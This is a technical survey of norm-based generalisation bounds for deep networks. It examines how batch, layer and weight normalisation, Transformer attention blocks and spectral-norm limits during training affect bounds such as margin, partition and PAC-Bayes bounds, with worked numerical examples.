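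Only the ratios sᵢ/σᵢ matter, and they describe the network after BN has rescaled its weights. They average about 18 per layer in ResNet18, although this may overstate the effective spectral norms.

Than compares a normalised network with an unnormalised one that has the same raw weights. Removing BN from a trained ResNet18 would produce a different function, with scores of a completely different size, and training without BN would not have led to those weights. A fair comparison would train both versions and use each one's own weights and margins. Than's ten-layer ReLU network has no normalisation, but its architecture is too different from ResNet18 for such a comparison. Wei and Ma's comparison of a WideResNet with and without BN is closer to a fair one.

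### The constants of the normalisation layers

Than's Lipschitz constant for BN is the Euclidean norm of the vector of factors 1/σₖ, although the largest factor would be enough. With this norm, BN would reduce the bound for ResNet18 by a factor of only about 260 instead of 10²⁵. If all d channels of a layer have the same standard deviation σ, the norm is √d/σ, which is √d times the largest factor. The standard network has five BN layers at each width of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the factors √d multiply to 2⁷⁵, or about 3.8 × 10²², over the 20 layers.

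The correct formula preserves the full reduction if the channels in each layer have similar variances. Otherwise, the channel with the smallest variance determines the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation (BN). If most channels in a layer have a standard deviation of 18 and one has a standard deviation of 1, the constant is about 1, so BN does not reduce the bound.

For LN, Than divides by the smallest standard deviation over all possible input vectors, which is √ε when ε is included. At ε = 10⁻⁵, each LN layer multiplies the limit by 316, and ten layers multiply it by 10²⁵. The large variances measured in trained networks cannot replace this minimum, because they describe typical features. Reducing the limit would require a lower bound on the spread of the features for every input in a region, including inputs outside the training set.

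Than acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the learned gains and shifts. When gains are included, the constant of a BN layer is the largest ratio of a unit's gain to its standard deviation. A gain of 2 in every layer would increase the limit for ResNet18 by a factor of about a million. If each gain equals the unit's standard deviation, BN no longer rescales anything, so the reduction disappears. Normalisation therefore makes the function class smaller only if the gains are limited too.

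The theorem also assumes that the layers form a chain, but ResNet18 has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Three of the 20 BN layers are on these shortcuts, in parallel with other layers. The constants of parallel paths add instead of multiplying, so a product over all 20 layers is not the limit for this architecture.

### The dispute over partition bounds

A much better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would still leave the term g. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and 200 regions that all contain examples, g is 58 percentage points. It reaches 100 points at about 465 regions. With so few regions, the distances λₖ within each region are large.

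The older bound by Xu and Mannor has a smaller term when most regions contain examples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

It is 7.6 points for 200 regions and stays below 100 points up to about 36,000 regions. It could replace g in Than's bound, because the proof only needs a limit on the total difference between the regions' probabilities and their observed shares. The newer expression is better when most regions are empty.

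The 2024 theorem by Than and colleagues uses the average difference in loss directly, which avoids the Lipschitz constant but requires information about new inputs. If the network classifies every training example in a region correctly, the average difference in classification error equals the test error in that region. The theorem is valid, but its right-hand side then largely contains the quantity it is supposed to bound.

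The computable bound in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* avoids this difficulty by using only the number of training examples in each region. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with 200 regions and 95% confidence, the bound is between 40% and 56% when the region centres are random points, and between 30% and 46% when they are found by clustering the validation images. The networks' test errors range from 12% to 30%.

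Bazinet and colleagues nevertheless classify partition-based bounds as vacuous because their values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are close to chance. They also object to forming the regions by clustering the training images. This objection concerns the bound's validity more than its size, since regions formed from separate images gave almost the same values. The ImageNet paper itself requires the partition to be independent of the training set. Random centres and validation images meet this requirement. A third partition in the paper is based on features from a pretrained ResNet-18, and it would not be independent if that network was trained on the same ImageNet images.

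Much of the numerical disagreement comes from the size of the data sets. With the ImageNet settings and 200 equally full regions, the formula adds about 26 percentage points to the training error for 1.28 million images, so the computable bound can be non-vacuous. For the 36,000 CIFAR-10 images that Bazinet and colleagues had left for training, it adds 116 points. Using fewer regions lowers the bound, but they tried between 5 and 200, and at 99% confidence their bound was still about 90%, which is almost useless.

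Neither result supports the claim about normalisation, because the computable bound does not depend on the Lipschitz constant. With random centres, the bound equals the training error plus 36.65 percentage points for each of the 30 networks. These include two VGG networks (convolutional networks without shortcuts), each with and without batch normalisation.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Partition bound |
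|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.46% | 30.07% | 55.11% |
| VGG13 with BN | 19.22% | 28.41% | 55.87% |
| VGG19 | 16.12% | 27.62% | 52.77% |
| VGG19 with BN | 15.94% | 25.78% | 52.59% |

BN reduced the test error by almost two points in both architectures, and the generalisation gap by about two points. But the bound for VGG13 rose because the training error rose, and the bound for VGG19 hardly changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* also reports a bound closely related to the one Than uses, estimated using validation images, which fell by two points with BN for both networks. However, labelled validation images are enough to show the improvement in test error without any bound.

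### Spherical sharpness

Kaifeng Lyu, Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora proposed a different explanation in 2022, based on spherical sharpness. Sharpness measures how strongly the training loss curves upwards when the weights move away from a minimum. For weights before a normalisation layer, sharpness depends on their arbitrary scale, because a step of the same size changes the loss less when the weight vector is longer. Spherical sharpness removes this dependence by measuring the curvature after rescaling the weight vector to length 1.

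As Than summarises the result, the bound applies to a network with random noise added to its weights. If μ is the typical length of the noise and τ is the spherical sharpness, the average test loss of the noisy network exceeds the training loss by at most about

$$\frac{\tau\mu^2}{2}+\frac{c}{\mu\sqrt n},$$

where c is of order ln n. Stronger noise increases the first term and reduces the second. With the best choice of μ, their sum is

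$$\frac32\left(\frac{\tau c^2}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For example, with n = 50,000 and c = ln n, the sum is 0.43 for a sharpness of 10 and 0.92 for a sharpness of 100. Halving the sharpness reduces the sum by about a fifth.

This bound contains a sharpness term but no raw weight norms and no explicit product over the layers. Lyu, Li and Arora also show that gradient descent with weight decay tends to reduce the spherical sharpness near a minimum. Training can therefore lower the sharpness term, which gives this explanation an advantage over one that depends only on the architecture.

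Than's objection is that the bound describes the noisy network and not the trained one. Weaker noise brings the noisy network closer to the trained one, but the term c/(μ√n) then grows without limit. In the example with a sharpness of 10, the best noise is about 17% as long as the weight vector. The PAC-Bayes margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues transfers its guarantee to the original network by requiring that the noise hardly changes any score. Adding this requirement here would bring back a limit on how much the layers magnify the noise.

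Than also points out that the sharpness bound assumes exact cancellation of the weights' scale, which a positive ε prevents, and that it does not show a cumulative benefit from many normalisation layers. The second objection is weak. Than's bound needs a reduction in every layer because it starts with a product over all layers, and the sharpness bound has no such product. However, Yang and colleagues found exploding gradients in deep networks with BN at initialisation, which suggests that the sharpness itself could grow with depth.

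### Weight normalisation with fixed lengths

Weight normalisation can remove the product of the weight norms if the lengths of the weight vectors are fixed instead of learned. *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* (Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies fully connected networks of this kind. In a layer with m units, each row of the weight matrix is scaled to length 1/√m, so the matrix has a Frobenius norm of exactly 1. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so no hidden layer can magnify a change in its input if the activation function has Lipschitz constant 1.

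The output layer's weights have length 1 at the start of training and may move at most ρ from their starting point. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 + ρ, whatever the depth and width. For inputs of length 1, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by a term of order √(L/n) for L layers. The bound of Golowich and colleagues for ReLU networks gives the same rate when every Frobenius norm is 1. With ten hidden layers, ρ = 1 and 50,000 examples, its complexity term is about 4.4% at a margin threshold of 1, ignoring constants.

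The bound on the Lipschitz constant and the generalisation bound do not depend on the lengths of the raw weight vectors, but the training guarantees improve when the shortest raw weight vector is longer.

The margin remains in the bound, and the fixed lengths can make it extremely small. Suppose every layer has 100 inputs and 100 units, and the weight vectors point in random directions. Each unit-length weight vector then has a squared inner product of about 1/100 with a unit-length input, so after the division by √100, the layer's output is about a tenth as long as its input. Over ten layers, the features shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰, and the margins shrink with them. At a margin threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the complexity term rises from 4.4% to 4.4 × 10⁸.

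The Frobenius norm causes the same loss in an ordinary network of identity matrices, where the product of the norms is 10¹⁰ for ten layers of width 100. Weight normalisation moves this factor from the weight norms to the margins. A layer preserves the length of its input only if all its weight vectors are parallel to that input, which makes the matrix rank one. The bound can therefore be small for networks with strongly aligned weights, but fixing the norms does not ensure that training finds such a network with large margins.

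If the gains are learned, as in Salimans and Kingma's original version of weight normalisation, the Frobenius norms can grow and their product over the layers reappears in the bound. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues acknowledge that they keep the scale fixed instead. Their result is best understood as a guarantee for networks with constrained norms, and weight normalisation makes that constraint easy to enforce. The guarantee does not carry over to batch or layer normalisation, as Than notes, since these do not limit the weights.

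### Normalised residual networks

Cheng and colleagues use a norm-based bound to study whether adding a layer to a trained network improves it. In their networks, each layer adds a correction h(z) to its input z and then normalises the sum. They insert a new layer whose correction is zero at first, so that it initially leaves the old network's predictions unchanged. If some small change to the new weights would lower the expected loss, the larger class contains a better network. Let Δ be the improvement that this network achieves on the whole distribution, and let Δ′ be any further reduction in training loss that the training algorithm finds. With high probability,

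$$\text{new expected loss}\le\text{old expected loss}-\Delta-\Delta'+2\epsilon_n,$$

where εₙ is the generalisation bound for the larger class.

Normalisation removes the growth of the feature norms from this bound. For RMSNorm without gain, every normalised vector has length at most √d at any depth. But the bound still depends on how much each layer magnifies changes in its input. Cheng and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant s of each correction and assume that every vector entering a normalisation layer has length at least r. If ε is negligible, RMSNorm's Lipschitz constant is then at most √d/r, and the whole layer's is at most (1 + s)√d/r.

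A simple case shows how restrictive the assumption about r is. Suppose s is below 1 and the corrections have no biases, so h(0) = 0. If z has length √d, the correction has length at most s√d, and the sum has length at least (1 − s)√d. Each layer can then magnify changes by at most (1 + s)/(1 − s), compared with 1 + s without normalisation.

| s in each layer | Limit over 20 layers without normalisation | Limit over 20 layers with RMSNorm |
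|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 3,325 | 3.5 billion |

In this worst-case calculation, normalisation keeps the feature norms constant but increases the bound on the Lipschitz constant. When a correction partly cancels its input, their sum is short, and RMSNorm magnifies changes in it when rescaling it to length √d. If s is 1 or more, a permitted correction can cancel its input completely. The sum then has no positive minimum length across all permitted weights, so the function class needs a further restriction to exclude such cases.

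The version with a positive ε avoids this restriction, but RMSNorm can then magnify changes to very short vectors by a factor of up to 1/√ε.

The two gains together must exceed 2εₙ to guarantee an improvement. If the old network and the improved network before further training both have a loss of about 0.05, the gains total at most about 0.1, so the generalisation bound εₙ would have to be below 0.05. Norm-based bounds for deep networks are usually far larger. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe their result as a qualitative mechanism. It gives the conditions under which an extra layer would help, but a vacuous εₙ cannot guarantee that it does.

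## Transformers whose token vectors are normalised

Transformers normalise their feature vectors in every block. Several proofs assume an idealised normalisation that caps every feature norm at 1 whatever the weights are, so the maximum norm R cannot grow with depth. Even with this cap, the norm-based bounds still grow exponentially with depth in general. The dependence on depth is mild only when the bounds count parameters instead of multiplying norms.

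### Attention and the unit-ball projection

A Transformer splits its input into T tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector of N numbers. These vectors are the rows of a matrix X. An attention head computes

$$f(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_{QK}X^{\top}\big)\,XW_V .$$

The product XW_QKXᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each output vector is therefore a weighted average of all the token vectors, multiplied by W_V.

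Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, study blocks that combine such a head with an activation function φ, a further matrix W_M and a normalisation Π:

$$\text{block}(X)=\Pi\big(\varphi(\Pi(f(X)))\,W_M\big),\qquad \Pi(z)=\frac{z}{\max(1,\lVert z\rVert)} .$$

The map Π projects each token vector separately onto the unit ball. It shortens a vector of length 5 to length 1 and leaves a vector of length 0.2 unchanged. After every block, each token vector therefore has norm at most 1, whatever the weights.

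RMSNorm also lengthens short vectors. With a gain of 1/√N, it would give every non-zero vector a length of 1 (ignoring ε), which is the maximum length the projection allows. The projection leaves two perpendicular vectors of length 0.1 unchanged, 0.14 apart, while RMSNorm with this gain moves them 1.41 apart. Edelman and colleagues prove that the projection never increases the distance between two vectors, whereas LN and RMSNorm can magnify small differences by a factor of up to 316 at unit gain. A learned gain can raise both this factor and the maximum length. Bounds for the projection therefore do not apply to standard Transformers, which also have residual connections.

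The cap of 1 on token length is partly a choice of units. With N = 768 and unit gain, RMSNorm produces tokens of length 27.7. If these are rescaled to length 1, W_QK must grow by a factor of 768 to keep the attention scores unchanged. A matrix with spectral norm 1 in the original network then has norm 768 in the theorem, or 96 if the network divides its scores by 8, as is usual for heads of dimension 64.

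### How later blocks magnify a change

Let s_QK, s_V and s_M be the spectral norms of the three matrices. Suppose that every token entering a block has norm at most 1, and that an error in an earlier block moves each token by at most ε. The error affects the attention average in two ways:

- **Tokens:** The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the movement of the tokens shifts their average by at most ε.
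- **Weights:** Each score is a product of two tokens and W_QK, so it changes by at most 2s_QK·ε. A lemma by Edelman and colleagues limits the total change in the softmax weights to twice that, or 4s_QK·ε. These weights multiply tokens of norm at most 1, so the average shifts by at most another 4s_QK·ε.

The matrices W_V and W_M and the activation function, with Lipschitz constant L_φ, can magnify this error further. The projections cannot. One block therefore magnifies an error by at most

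$$C = L_\varphi\, s_V\, s_M\,(1+4s_{QK}),$$

and an error in the first of L blocks can grow by a factor of C^(L−1) before it reaches the output. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, state this product explicitly in their theorem.

The cap on token norms keeps C smaller. If the tokens had norm R, the term 4s_QK would become 4s_QK·R², because a token norm enters once through the scores and once through the average. Without normalisation, R could also grow from block to block. For ten blocks with s_V·s_M = 2, L_φ = s_QK = 1 and inputs of norm 1, the cap gives C = 10 and a total magnification of at most 10¹⁰. Without the cap, the token norms can double in every block, and the same calculation gives about 2 × 10³⁶. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), the first version of the paper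 by Edelman and colleagues, also notes that dropping the normalisation worsens the dependence on the spectral norms.

But the difference between two inputs can grow exponentially with depth even when no token reaches the cap. In an input with a single token, that token always has attention weight 1. If W_QK is zero, W_V is twice the identity, W_M is the identity and φ is the ReLU, each block doubles a token with non-negative entries until the token reaches length 1. Nine blocks turn the single-token inputs (0.0005, 0) and (0.001, 0) into (0.256, 0) and (0.512, 0), so the difference between them grows 512-fold without the projection changing either token.

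The formula still has an exponential factor when the spectral norms are 1. With L_φ = 1, these norms give C = 5, and an error in the first of 12 blocks can grow by a factor of 5¹¹, or about 49 million. This conflicts with a remark in the 2021 version that norms of at most 1 avoid an exponential dependence on depth. A sharper estimate for softmax, that the total change in the attention weights is at most the largest change in a score, lowers C only to 3 and the growth factor to about 177,000. Limiting s_QK to 1/4 and s_V·s_M to 1/2 would give C = 1 in the original formula, and Transformers trained under a Lipschitz limit follow a similar approach.

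### Two norm-based bounds

The bound of Edelman and colleagues has the same structure as the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues. If all blocks share the same norm limits and the output is w·z, where z is the final vector of one chosen token and w has length at most 1, the gap is at most of order

$$\left(1+\xi\sum_{i=1}^{L}C^{\frac23(L-i)}\right)^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(NnT)}{n}},$$

$$\xi=b_M^{2/3}+(2L_\varphi s_Ms_V\,b_{QK})^{2/3}+(L_\varphi s_M\,b_V)^{2/3},$$

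plus a confidence term, for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. The quantities b are limits on the (2,1) norms. For 12 blocks with L_φ and all the norms equal to 1, the expression in front of the square root is about 620 million. Without magnification by later blocks, it would be about 290.

In an ordinary ReLU network, large margins can offset a large product of norms. Normalising the token vectors prevents this in a Transformer, because the final token vector then has length at most 1 and the output cannot exceed the length of w. Larger norms in the earlier matrices can raise C without raising this limit.

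Trauger and Tewari remove the sequence length T from the bound. They approximate the weight matrix itself in the Frobenius norm, rather than covering its outputs on all nT training tokens. A small error in this norm guarantees a small error in the output on every vector of bounded length. Their theorem requires a limit on the matrix's (1,1) norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

For typical values, the improvement is small. With N = 768, T = 512 and n = 50,000, replacing ln(NnT) with ln(2N² + 1) reduces the square root by about 23%. But the (1,1) norm can be √N times the (2,1) norm. For example, if every entry of a 768-by-768 matrix is 1/768, the (2,1) norm is 27.7 and the (1,1) norm is 768. The result matters more for very long sequences, because the older bound keeps growing with T.

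Trauger and Tewari also trained a Transformer with one attention layer on 300 artificial sequences, each labelled with the majority value at nine fixed positions. As the sequence length rose from 20 to 200, neither the largest generalisation gap over five runs nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed a clear trend. This result supports the claim about sequence length but does not test the dependence on depth.

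### Schatten indices chosen after training

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce the power of C by adapting the rank-sparse method of Ledent and colleagues, which combines parameter counting with norms. For a Schatten index p between 0 and 2, a matrix W contributes a term of order

$$\big(\lVert W\rVert_{S_p}^{p}\big)^{\frac1{p+2}}\;C^{\frac{Lp}{p+2}}\;L^{\frac p{p+2}}\;N^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}} .$$

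The bound is the sum of these terms over all matrices, multiplied by √(ln(nT)/n), apart from further logarithms and smaller terms. The constant C again depends on the limits on the spectral norms and on L_φ. The table uses C = 5, L = 12 and N = 768.

| p | Power of C | Depth factor | Power of N | Hidden-dimension factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 28 |
| 1 | L/3 | 625 | 2/3 | 84 |
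| 2 | L/2 | 15,625 | 3/4 | 146 |

The corresponding depth factor in the older bounds is C^L, or about 244 million. At p = 0, C^L appears only inside a logarithm, where it becomes L ln C, or about 19, because a parameter-counting bound depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the cover.

The new bound, however, contains an explicit power of the hidden dimension N. The bound of Edelman and colleagues contains N only inside a logarithm, although (2,1) norms usually grow with N too. If one limits the Frobenius norms instead, their bound grows like √N in the worst case, and the new bound at p = 2 grows like N^(3/4). The ratio of these two rates is N^(1/4), or about 5.3 for N = 768, which is small compared with the saving in the depth factor at C = 5.

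As with the rank-sparse bounds, one can choose p for each matrix after training. This adds a term of order L ln(L + ln N) to the ln(1/δ) in the confidence term. With 12 blocks, N = 768, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the confidence term rises from about 1 percentage point to about 3, ignoring constants. The limits on the spectral norms must still be fixed in advance.

A positive p is rarely the best choice in deep networks. Sakai and Imaizumi analyse the case where the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−τ). If C^L·L equals N^κ, the best p is 1/τ when τ is greater than κ, and 0 otherwise. For the values in the table, κ is about 3.3, so a positive p would help only if the tenth singular value were less than about 1/1,900 of the largest.

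### The BERT Miniatures comparison

Sakai and Imaizumi used BERT Miniatures, a family of small language models that Turc and colleagues released in 2019, to compare their bound with that of Edelman and colleagues. For each of 24 models, with 2 to 12 layers and hidden dimensions from 128 to 768, they computed the leading factor of both bounds from the trained weights, leaving out constants and logarithms. Relative to the smallest model in each series, their own factor grew more slowly with both depth and hidden dimension.

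The best index was p = 0 for every matrix in all 24 models. At p = 0 the leading factor depends on the weights only through their ranks, so its growth follows from the architecture. Each layer has N/64 attention heads, and each head has a query-key matrix and a value matrix of rank at most 64. The layer also has two feedforward matrices of rank at most N. If every matrix has the highest rank that its shape permits, the leading factor is

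$$L\left(\frac{N^{3/2}}{4}+2N\right)+\sqrt L .$$

It grows sixfold as the depth increases from 2 to 12 layers, and elevenfold as the hidden dimension increases from 128 to 768. An untrained model with random weights would have the same value, so the slow growth is not evidence that training finds simple weights. Sakai and Imaizumi acknowledge that the experiment mainly illustrates the rank-based case, not adaptation to the singular values.

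The norm-based factor grows much faster because it multiplies the magnifications of successive layers together and sums the contributions of the attention heads within each layer. With 12 heads and all spectral norms equal to 1, each additional layer would multiply the factor by about 68.

The comparison does not provide an error guarantee for any of these models. The theorem does not cover BERT's residual connections, LN or multiple heads, and the models were released without the training losses needed to calculate a generalisation gap. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous. For the largest model, the formula above gives a leading factor of about 82,000. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, this factor divided by √n is below 1 only when n exceeds 6.8 billion examples.

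### A rate of 1/n

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for bounds that shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. They use the offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large function values:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sup_g\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)^2\right].$$

Here g is the difference between a network's expected loss on an input and that of the best network in the class. If g has a root-mean-square value of a on the data, its agreement with random signs is typically of order a/√n. Subtracting the penalty βa² leaves a/√n − βa², which is at most 1/(4βn) for every a. For a cover with K entries and accuracy δ, the bound is of order (1 + ln K)/n + δ.

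Normalisation helps with the penalty because the strength β depends on the range of the loss, and capping the length of the final token vector gives a limit on this range that depends only on the length of w. In the single-layer version, which has no final normalisation, the range also depends on the norms of the other weight matrices. The hidden layers still affect the multi-layer bound through ln K.

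Li and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the network with the lowest training loss minus the lowest expected loss in the class. Their result holds on average over training sets and assumes that training finds the exact minimum, so it does not bound the generalisation gap of a particular trained Transformer.

Li and colleagues give one version of their bound with limits on the (1,1) norms and another with limits on the ranks and spectral norms. The norm version appears to contain an error. Trauger and Tewari's theorem already gives ln K as a constant divided by δ², but Li and colleagues take the logarithm of this expression again. With the correct value, the best choice of δ in their bound gives a rate of only n^(−1/3), slower than 1/√n.

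In the rank version, ln K grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so the rate is 1/n up to logarithms. The magnification by later blocks also appears only inside logarithms. However, Li and colleagues assume that ln K for matrices of rank r is proportional to r, and the lemma they cite fixes the r-dimensional subspace in advance. When training can choose the subspace, Sakai and Imaizumi's cover has 2Nr in place of r. For 12 blocks with three matrices each, N = 768 and rank 64, the 2Nr terms sum to about 3.5 million.

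Ignoring constants and logarithms, a faster rate makes the bound smaller only if there are more than about 3.5 million examples. With 350 million examples, the faster rate lowers the complexity term from 10% to 1%. With 50,000 examples, it raises the term from about 840% to 7,100%.

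## Controlling singular values during training

Normalisation layers act on the features and leave the product of the spectral norms free to grow. Training can limit that product directly by keeping the singular values of every weight matrix within a chosen range. This makes the classical bounds smaller unless the margins shrink at least as fast. The test error sometimes falls too, but the two changes often differ greatly in size.

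### Ways to change the singular values

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of a matrix W without decomposing it. It starts with a random input vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

$$u = \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv\rVert},\qquad v = \frac{W^{\top}u}{\lVert W^{\top}u\rVert}.$$

Each round turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.71, the estimates starting from v = (1, 0) are 5, 6.67 and 6.71. Weights change little between training steps, so most methods reuse the previous step's vectors and run only one round per step.

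The main methods differ in how they affect the other singular values. The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.1.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | 3.6, 0.9, 0.09 |
| Penalty on the spectral norm, with a 10% reduction | 3.6, 1, 0.1 |
| Spectral normalisation: divide by the spectral norm | 1, 0.25, 0.025 |
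| Clipping at 1 | 1, 1, 0.1 |
| Bounding between 0.67 and 1.5 | 1.5, 1, 0.67 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 |

Clipping gives the matrix closest to the original, in the Frobenius norm, among those whose spectral norm is within the limit. But it also makes the singular values more equal. In the example, the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm rises from 1.03 to 1.42, while spectral normalisation leaves it unchanged. The classical bounds contain both the product of the spectral norms and such ratios, so clipping reduces the product but can increase the ratios.

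### The spectral norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer stores its filters in an array called the kernel. With m input channels, m output channels and k × k filters, one can reshape the kernel into an m × mk² matrix. This matrix maps one image patch to the outputs at one position. The full layer maps all q × q positions at once, so its matrix is mq² × mq².

A convolutional layer's full matrix and its reshaped kernel can have different spectral norms because the patches overlap. With k × k filters, each pixel belongs to up to k² patches, so changing one pixel can change the output for all of them. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 filter whose nine entries are all 1/3 reshapes to one row with Euclidean norm 1, so the reshaped kernel's spectral norm is 1. On a constant image, the filter adds nine equal pixels and divides by 3, so away from the edges the output is three times the input.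 For filters applied at every position, the layer's spectral norm lies between 1 and k times that of the reshaped kernel. Over ten layers of 3 × 3 filters, the product of the reshaped kernels' norms can therefore underestimate the product of the layers' norms by a factor of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) measured the difference between kernel norms and layer norms in an AlexNet with two convolutional layers. When they limited the kernel norms to 1.60, the layers had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. They therefore run power iteration on the layer itself, using the convolution in place of W and the transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ. This works for any stride (the step between filter positions) and any treatment of the image edges.

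Clipping requires all the singular values. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) computes them exactly for a convolution with stride 1 that wraps around at the edges. Such a layer turns a wave of one spatial frequency into a wave of the same frequency, so on a grid of q × q positions it treats each of the q² frequencies separately. If the layer has m input and m output channels, a Fourier transform of the filters gives one m × m matrix per frequency, and the layer's singular values are those of all these matrices combined. Ignoring constant factors, this takes roughly 7 × 10⁷ operations for 64 channels and 16 × 16 positions, compared with 4 × 10¹² for decomposing the full matrix.

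Clipping the singular values can spread a 3 × 3 filter over the whole image. Sedghi and colleagues then set all entries outside the original 3 × 3 area to zero, which can push the norm above the limit again. Repeating both steps leads to a 3 × 3 filter with a norm within the limit, but they found that doing one round occasionally during training was usually close enough.

Most real layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the Fourier result is only approximate for them. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes a correction. For strides above 1, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no known practical way to compute all the singular values and uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*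 (2022) describes another approach, which stores the layer in decomposed form from the start so that training can set several singular values directly.

### A hundredfold smaller bound with the same test error

Farnia and colleagues divide a layer's weights by a constant only when the layer's spectral norm exceeds a limit β. They choose β using validation images. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without BN, weight decay or dropout, using both ordinary and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack changes each image slightly to increase the loss, and the network trains on the changed images. The accuracies for adversarial training were measured on attacked images.

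| Training | Training accuracy without → with the limit | Test accuracy without → with the limit | Reduction in the margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% → 100% | 79% → 79% | about 10² |
| Adversarial, one gradient step | 98% → 93% | 54% → 63% | about 10⁵ |
| Adversarial, 15 gradient steps | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% | about 10⁵ |

In ordinary training, the bound fell a hundredfold while the generalisation gap stayed at 21 percentage points. In adversarial training, test accuracy rose by 9 and 12 points, which is tiny compared with the change in the bound. The reductions are relative, so they do not show that any bound fell below 100%.

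The larger reduction in adversarial training comes partly from the formula. For ordinary training, Farnia and colleagues use the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, which is proportional to the product P of the spectral norms. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, so the adversarial version must also limit how much noise in the weights changes that gradient. For an attack with one gradient step, this replaces P with

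$$P\left(1+\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\,P\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}s_j\right),$$

where ε is the length of the attack and κ is the smallest length of the gradient. The last term can grow like P³, so a hundredfold smaller product can reduce it up to a millionfold. The theorem also excludes ReLUs, which the standard AlexNet uses.

The results for ordinary training vary between networks. On CIFAR-10, the limit raised the test accuracy of a ResNet from 80% to 83% and that of a two-layer fully connected network from 51% to 56%. On MNIST, two of three networks did best on validation data without the limit, as did AlexNet on photographs of house numbers.

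Farnia and colleagues also compared the spectral limit with other methods in adversarial training with 15 gradient steps. Validation accuracy was 48% without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with BN, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the limit. Applying the limit to the reshaped kernels instead of the layers gave 55%.

### Why norms of one still leave a rich class

Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network without biases by its spectral norm does not change the predicted classes. Any classifier that the architecture can express, including one that memorises random labels, can therefore be written with spectral norms of one. The bound does not change either, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the product of the spectral norms. If the product was 10⁶ and the smallest margin was 5, they become 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

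A spectral limit shrinks the function class only when combined with a margin requirement. If a two-class network has Lipschitz constant 1 and two training images with opposite labels are 0.2 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.2, so the network cannot have a margin above 0.1 on both. Random labelling gives many similar images opposite labels, which forces small margins. Similar images usually have the same true label, so larger margins are possible with true labels. Farnia and colleagues found that networks with a suitable spectral limit struggled to fit random labels but had the same or better test accuracy on the true ones.

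Spectral norms of 1 do not ensure a useful bound, even with the largest possible margins. For example, a network might have ten layers of width 1,000 with orthogonal weight matrices, and be trained on 50,000 inputs of length 1. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a (2,1) norm of 1,000, so the covering expression C is about 31,600. No margin can exceed 2, so the complexity term is at least 7,000%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Only reference matrices close to the trained weights could lower this value.

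### Clipping weights before batch normalisation

Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation and clipped the singular values of its layers every 100 steps. Without clipping, the layers had spectral norms between 2.5 and 2.8.

| Limit on each convolution | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| 2.5 or 3.0 | little change |
| 1.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
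| 0.1 | 6.7% |

The 0.9-point improvement is in test error, and Sedghi and colleagues do not calculate a bound. Limiting the raw weights in this network would not reduce a valid bound anyway, because BN cancels any rescaling of them. Clipping also makes the singular values more equal and raises the effective learning rate by shortening the raw weight vectors. BN does not cancel these two effects, and the experiment does not separate them.

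Sedghi and colleagues also tried 150 combinations of limits and training settings without BN. Clipping again improved the best result, and it made training less sensitive to the settings. In the network with BN, clipping the singular values of the reshaped kernels gave the same best accuracy as clipping those of the layers. The improvement therefore did not require precise control of the layers' spectral norms, unlike in the adversarial experiment of Farnia and colleagues, which used no BN.

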